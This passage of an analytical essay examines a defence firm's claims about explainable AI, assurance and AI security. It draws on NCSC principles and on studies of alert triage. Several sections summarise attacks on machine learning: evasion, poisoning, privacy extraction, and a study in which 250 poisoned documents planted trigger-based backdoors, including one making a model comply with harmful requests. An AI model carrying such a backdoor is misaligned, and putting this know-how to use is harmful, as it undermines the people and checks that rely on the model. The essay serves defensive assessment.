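Language models are also now used to sort network alerts, as Perception did. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI agent that analysts used in a working security operations centre, where staff investigate signs of attack. One analyst said that the agent left more time to go deeper into each case, which supports Roke's argument for delegating routine work. Another said that, to trust the agent more, they "would need to see the pathway" to its conclusion. Yet the same analyst was among those who asked during maintenance when the agent would be back, so people may come to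 rely on a system without inspecting its reasoning, even if they want to inspect it.

Language models now also explain the outputs of other systems. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes them as a natural way to turn SHAP-style scores into language analysts can use. In 2023 Roke could contrast its explainable product with an opaque chatbot, but an opaque model can now supply a fluent explanation on request. Customers therefore have to ask whether the explanation matches the reasoning that produced the output.

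### Do explanations improve decisions?

Roke's government catalogue entry, *Understanding Complex Behaviour and Events*, lists "enhanced decision-making and situational awareness through explainable AI" as a benefit. Network defence is a good place to test this claim, because Roke has sold its threat-monitoring technology in that field and analysts there have to judge many alerts quickly.

In *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24 over three months. The interviewees ranged from junior staff who sort alerts to senior threat hunters. Most wanted a short reason and a recommended next step when they were busy, with more detail available later. They had more trust in explanations that referred to their own organisation, for example by mentioning a similar past attack.

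This is mostly evidence about what analysts like. One slightly alarming finding is that participants were willing to accept less accurate AI outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Rastogi and colleagues present this as a sign of how much explanations matter, but it could equally mean that convincing explanations make people accept bad answers.

Rastogi and colleagues also propose that trust rises with moderate detail and falls when there is too much. But the scores they publish, an extract covering ten analysts, rise throughout, from 4–5 out of ten for low detail to 6–7 for medium and 8–9 for high. Overload is still plausible, and some interviewees complained of it.

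The study's only performance figures come from a small simulation in which analysts sorted ten alerts. With explanations adapted to their role, analysts took 3.3 minutes on average, compared with 4.1 with basic explanations, and reported 18% less mental workload. Their trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64%, but a person who trusted a confidently wrong model would also score well on this measure. Rastogi and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how often they were right. Both groups had explanations, so the simulation can't show whether explanations are better than none.

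*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) did measure accuracy. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each judged sixteen simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation.

| Style of explanation | Correct decisions | Mental workload (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence display | 65% | 37.5 |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 42.1 |
| "What would change the result" | 78% | 58.3 |
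| Confidence display with optional rationale | 82% | 49.6 |

The style mattered, and novices trusted the written rationales too much. But the experiment was small, Rajhans works for a security vendor, and it again had no group without explanations.

Experiments that do include such a comparison are less encouraging. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help, and adding a language model's analysis didn't significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of those who saw only the AI's prediction did better than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations added little to the bare prediction in visual puzzles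 but were the most effective form of support in language-based logic problems.

The split may arise because readers can check each step of a logical argument but can verify little in a description of a picture. That would favour Roke's design, because STARTLE collects further evidence that an operator could check against other instruments. However, nobody has published such a test of STARTLE, and solving puzzles is very different from defending a warship from attack.

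In a case study, Roke says STARTLE focuses on explainability so that operators "can gain confidence in the recommendations". Taken literally, that is the wrong goal, because operators' confidence should depend on whether STARTLE is right. Rajhans advises designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than the most trust. A better trial would include some false warnings and count how often the explanations led sailors to reject them.

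### The principle of understanding

Roke sets a higher standard for STARTLE than the 2022 policy does. The policy lets the ministry audit a system's outputs when it can't explain the system, and Roke's repeated, quantitative assessment of foundation models is close to that fallback. Both approaches can fit the policy, but Roke doesn't say which tasks are too dangerous for a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect, which a customer choosing between STARTLE and an adapted language model for the same warship would need to know.

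Under the policy, operators also need to understand where a system performs badly, such as how often it misses a low-flying missile in rough seas. Explanations of STARTLE's alerts can't show this, because a missed missile produces no alert. Operators would need test results, and Roke hasn't published any.

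## Assurance: speed, risk and security

Assurance requires evidence that the tests were good enough, as well as the test results themselves. In its September 2023 article on ethical AI, which cites the 2022 policy, Roke responds to some people's worry that the UK's caution will let less scrupulous adversaries get ahead. It says that "with the correct engineering procedures" AI can deliver its benefits safely, legally and ethically, and that the extra care could even make a system more effective.

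### Does careful engineering make AI more effective?

Roke's claim about safety is hard to disprove, because whenever a system turns out to be dangerous, anyone can say the engineering wasn't correct. Roke could make the claim testable by listing the procedures it means, but the article doesn't list them. Legality and ethics also depend on decisions that engineers don't make. Even if a drone program recognised military trucks perfectly, a commander could use it to plan an attack that would kill an unlawful number of civilians.

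Roke gives one example to support its claim about effectiveness. It says that when its staff take extra care in curating data for privacy reasons, they produce better training data and so a better system. This is plausible, because someone who removes faces and number plates from video frames will also notice duplicates, wrong labels and footage from a faulty camera. But the gain then comes from looking closely at the data, which a team could do without protecting anyone's privacy.

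Removing material can also make a system worse. If curators delete every frame that shows an identifiable person, the drone program will train on few images of vehicles in towns, where telling a bus from a troop carrier matters most. If they blur the faces instead, the program may learn to identify people by the blur.

Other aims conflict more directly. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, published *Principles for the security of machine learning* in 2022, which asks developers to weigh security against how much a model's output reveals. Seeing that a model is 83% confident it has identified a vehicle helps an analyst, but an attacker can watch the same number while adjusting the vehicle's disguise until the model stops recognising it. The NCSC also suggests putting fixed rules around a model to limit the damage it can do, and accepts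 that these rules may make the model less effective.

The UK Ministry of Defence says in JSP 936 that responsible development will "ultimately" give the forces more effective AI, but also that ethical risks may sometimes require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, which the Responsible AI Senior Officer has to manage. The two statements are compatible if responsible development usually, but not always, makes AI more effective. Roke claims no more than that when it writes "could even", but it gives no example of a case where responsible development requires a trade-off and doesn't say what it would do in one.

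Roke also thinks that many organisations look for algorithm specialists when they need deep expertise in data curation and in "AI systems engineering", which considers the whole operation, including the human's part in it. For example, an algorithm specialist might raise a detector's accuracy from 94% to 96% on a set of test images. A systems engineer would ask whether the drone's radio link can carry video as sharp as those images and whether the analyst has time to check each alert, because the improvement is worth very little if either answer is no.

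The NCSC partly agrees. It wants teams to have expertise in the whole system and "not just AI/ML knowledge", but it wants both systems and AI experts involved in the design. This seems right, because a systems engineer who doesn't look inside the model may never ask whether someone tampered with its training. Roke's advice also suits its business, since it integrates small companies' algorithms into military equipment and the article invites such companies to work with it.

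### Data, analytics and code

In the Sensorium paper, Roke divides what needs assuring into data, analytics and code. Suppose a commander is using this imagined command centre to decide whether to send a convoy over a bridge:

- *Data*: Roke wants proof that sources are authentic and that nobody has tampered with them, with encryption to protect data on the way. An enemy who replaced a drone's live video with last week's could show the commander a bridge that has since collapsed.
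- *Analytics*: Roke wants algorithms that are transparent, repeatable and explainable, and tests to confirm that their results are accurate. The software might rate a report as reliable because three sources agree, when all three copied it from one satellite image.
- *Code*: Roke wants secure coding standards, regular in-depth code reviews and penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in. Someone might have added a component that works normally but also sends the convoy's route to the enemy.

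Roke adds privacy, bias, cyber security and regular audits of whether the system stays within its intended boundaries. Separating these requirements is useful because each kind of failure needs a different check. But Roke sets them for a concept, without giving evidence about a system or saying how much evidence would be enough. Some of the measures also miss an important type of error. For example, if the enemy builds a dummy bridge a kilometre downstream, encryption ensures that the picture arrives unaltered but doesn't reveal that it is misleading.

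The code reviews conflict with Roke's aim for users without programming skills to build new analyses "just-in-time" with low-code tools, which assemble software from ready-made blocks. An officer could connect the blocks in ten minutes, while an in-depth review might take days. Roke recognises that low-code infrastructure needs assurance, but doesn't say who would provide it at that speed. Engineers could review the blocks in advance and restrict how users combine them. Even then, two sound blocks can fail when combined, for instance if one gives distances in metres and the next reads them as feet. The NCSC adds that people who use low-code tools may not think of themselves as writing programs, although they use techniques with known security weaknesses.

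Roke faces the same problem on a larger scale when it helps defence customers set up "software factories" meant to release new software quickly. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence warns that continuous release can be "problematic for dependable systems", because teams start coding the next version before they finish testing the last, and shortcuts accumulate.

### Attacks on the machine learning lifecycle

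Roke's best-documented work on AI security was for the NCSC, which wanted principles that developers could easily understand. Roke describes the project in roughly these steps:

1. It placed a machine learning specialist in the NCSC's team to research the threats.
2. The team mapped each type of attack to the point in the machine learning lifecycle where the attacker needs access.
3. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, attacked a generic workflow to find its most vulnerable parts.
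4. Many different attacks turned out to need the same weak points, so the team wrote principles to protect those points, and listed the relevant attacks under each.
5. Roke tried the principles on its own projects, including an AI system that looks for cancerous growths in CT scans.

The NCSC's 2022 document confirms that the principles came from red-teaming a generic workflow. An updated version, *Machine learning principles*, describes three types of attack. Evasion attacks use a misleading input to make a model fail. Poisoning attacks corrupt its training. Privacy attacks extract confidential information, such as the training data, or copy the model itself. An attacker who can query a model without limit can copy it and search for inputs that fool it, so restricting and logging queries makes both attacks harder.

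This is an efficient way to defend a system, because developers don't have to predict the next attack if they can protect the access it would need. It works best when the owner controls that access, as with a model on a company's server. A drone's owner has less control, because an enemy can always put things in front of its camera and may recover the model if it crashes. The principles also don't specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. This is a significant gap for defence, since JSP 936 mentions reinforcement learning in command and control and in autonomous systems.

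The NCSC says the principles are neither a checklist nor "a comprehensive assurance framework". A supplier that follows them has probably avoided common mistakes, but still has to show that its particular system is secure.

### The 250-document warning

Roke's chief technology officer, Matthew Albans, warned in The AI Journal in July 2026 that data poisoning is a "low-barrier, high-impact threat", because as few as 250 malicious documents can alter a model's behaviour "without obvious detection" (as summarised in Roke, 2026). *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) describes data corruption as a possible military strategy now that forces use AI to analyse large amounts of data.

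The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models in four sizes, varying the number of poisoned documents in the training data. The poisoned documents were meant to create a simple backdoor, making a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

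Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in the study, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of average length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training data.

Albans is right that the barrier may be low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish material that ends up in a language model's training data. The study offers less support for calling the attack "high-impact". Its main backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and its largest model was small by current standards, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, further training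 on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

The phrase "without obvious detection" is partly right, because ordinary tests can miss a backdoor when the model behaves normally without the trigger. But Souly and colleagues didn't test whether developers could find the poisoned documents. They also note that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has acted.

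They also tested an attack that may matter more to defence. They poisoned the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt an existing model, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. A military team that adapts a shared base model therefore can't rely on the volume of its own data to dilute the poison. However, an attacker would first need access to that data, and researchers know less about how feasible this is. The experiments covered only language models, so the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to a program that finds vehicles in video.

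Sackley goes further than the study in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, claiming that nobody can filter poisoned data out later. He is more convincing when he complains that the UK has no standard for a trusted training dataset. JSP 936 partly fills this gap for defence. It requires teams to assure and document the origin of all training and test data, including third-party data, partly to exclude vulnerabilities planted by an adversary. This is feasible for ten thousand drone images, but very hard for a foundation model trained on much of the public web.

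Backdoors also undermine the ministry's fallback for systems that nobody can explain, which is to test them, so assessors need to know where the data came from as well as how the model performs. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) argues that a human supervisor doesn't solve the problem either, because people can't catch failures they can't see. It calls for continuous testing and for stress tests under real-world conditions.

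### The argument from Ukraine

All these checks take time, and Roke's *Lessons from Ukraine for UK Defence* (2025) is about how to do them faster. It concerns defence systems in general and doesn't mention AI. Roke argues as follows:

1. In Ukraine, both sides now adapt their drones, electronic warfare and other technology within weeks.
2. Traditional assurance, such as certifying that an aircraft is fit to fly, is thorough but slow, because it was meant for equipment that changes gradually. It could become a bottleneck that lets adversaries field new systems first.
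3. The UK can't respond by skipping the checks. It is not yet at war, and its troops need equipment that is safe, predictable and trusted.
4. The ministry should therefore work with trusted mission partners, who know it well enough to "scale the assurance process intelligently and dynamically".

Roke gives no figures for how long assurance takes, and assurance may not be the main cause of delay. Speeding it up won't help much if procurement takes years. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 interviews with people from government and industry. They found that procurement was slow, and one interviewee said that buying AI models in the same way as tanks would produce "one model a decade". The researchers also found a shortage of skills and a lack of funding, with most of the money for autonomy not arriving until 2027.

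How much risk is worth taking also depends on whether a country is at war. A Ukrainian unit under daily attack may sensibly accept a drone jammer that fails one time in five if it would otherwise have none, while a British unit on exercise loses little by waiting another month for a better one.

Roke's idea of scaling the checks is still good. For example, a British unit might need an updated jammer in two weeks because enemy drones have switched to a new radio frequency, while full recertification would take six months. Assessors could test whether the jammer blocks the new frequency and whether it disrupts friendly radios, without retesting the unchanged power supply. A mission partner who knows that the unit operates beside a helicopter landing site might add a test that an outsider wouldn't think of.

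Scaling saves less work when the update involves machine learning. Retraining a detector to recognise a new drone usually changes values throughout the model, so the detector may get worse at recognising the old ones. The model may have no part that, like the power supply, assessors can safely ignore. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after such an update.

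Roke calls its goal "calibrated confidence", which it contrasts with "rigid compliance". By "calibrated" it seems to mean something close to proportionate, with more evidence where failure would be worse, rather than the statistical sense in which events given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. The ministry's JSP 936 similarly requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it. Roke also wants assurance to work "without constraining adaptation", but assurance sometimes has to constrain it. If tests show that the new jammer cuts off the helicopters' radios, the unit shouldn't get it in two weeks. Under JSP 936, the ministry must not adopt an AI system if the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk.

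Roke says this kind of assurance should be *sensible* (aligned with the mission and proportionate to risk), *safe* (systems protect lives and keep their integrity) and *shared* (based on mutual understanding between the ministry, frontline users and industry). These aims are reasonable, but they don't specify how many tests an assessor should run on the jammer or how much interference is acceptable. Under Roke's argument, the mission partner has a large part in deciding both.

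### Who should judge the evidence?

The need for faster, proportionate checks doesn't by itself show that a supplier should scale them, because the ministry could hire more testers, automate the tests or pay an outside laboratory. To favour the mission partner, Roke has to assume that only someone close to the customer knows the mission well enough. Roke's *Strategic Intent to Operational Reality* (2025) says that partners should embed alongside defence teams and "own outcomes". Roke offers ZODIAC as an example, and says that an exercise in the United States made the UK the US Army's first "digital interoperable partner". That would be good evidence that the systems can exchange data, but not about who should assess them.

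An embedded supplier has a financial interest in the result and shares the customer's deadline. With two days left, an engineer who has worked beside the unit for a year may honestly conclude that the interference test can wait. Knowing the customer's appetite for risk makes that conclusion easier to reach. A bold commander and a cautious one should receive the same estimate of how often the jammer fails, even if they then decide differently whether to accept it. If the person making the estimate already knows what the commander would accept, that knowledge can influence the estimate.

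Under JSP 936, risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate, and a separate team must verify a machine learning model with data that the developers didn't use. Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, should have an independent mechanism for ethics assurance. JSP 936 requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in the ministry's own, although teams may need extra assurance capabilities to make up for missing evidence.

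The evidence needed for assurance is often missing. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* warns that suppliers may be reluctant to share all the relevant information about a system. They sometimes have a good reason, since the NCSC advises developers not to publish details that would help an attacker. This justifies withholding test results from the public, but not from an assessor with security clearance.

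Karner and colleagues found that the ministry isn't well placed to make that judgement. Their interviewees called AI assurance in defence "nascent" and "not mature", and saw suppliers' claims about the safety of their own products as self-assessment. No authoritative independent body can inspect and approve AI systems for defence. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a techUK guest article, describes how this forces a buyer who can't work out how a system fails to rely on the vendor. It also argues that starting assurance early makes rapid deployment sustainable, which supports Roke's view that speed and safety can go together.

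The best reply on Roke's behalf is that independent assessors are of little use if they don't know enough about the system and its intended use. For example, a laboratory that didn't know about the helicopter landing site could certify the jammer and miss its most dangerous fault. Karner and colleagues report that outside assurance companies often lack access to training data and to details of how the forces will use a system. No scheme certifies these companies, so customers struggle to tell good ones from bad. Powell and Oswald (2024) conclude in *AI Assurance for UK National Security* that national security bodies can't keep pace with the latest AI without industry's help in designing and developing it.

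A mixed arrangement would keep most of the advantages of both. One government interviewee told Karner and colleagues of an ambition for the government to set the criteria and thresholds, industry to assure its systems against them, and the government to validate the results, either itself or through a third party. In the jammer's case, the ministry would fix the maximum interference before work began, which would make the limit much harder to relax two days before a deadline. The mission partner would design and run most of the tests, using its knowledge of the unit, and a small separate team would repeat the critical ones.

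Roke's articles are compatible with this arrangement. Roke wants "evidenced confidence" and shared assurance, and it argues that the armed forces should own their data and intellectual property, which would make it easier to hand a system to another assessor. But it doesn't propose a separate judge or say who should decide when the partner and the customer disagree. The arrangement also depends on government staff who can choose a sensible threshold and recognise a weak test. Defence is short of such people, and outside testers would only partly help, because someone in the ministry would still have to know which testers to trust.
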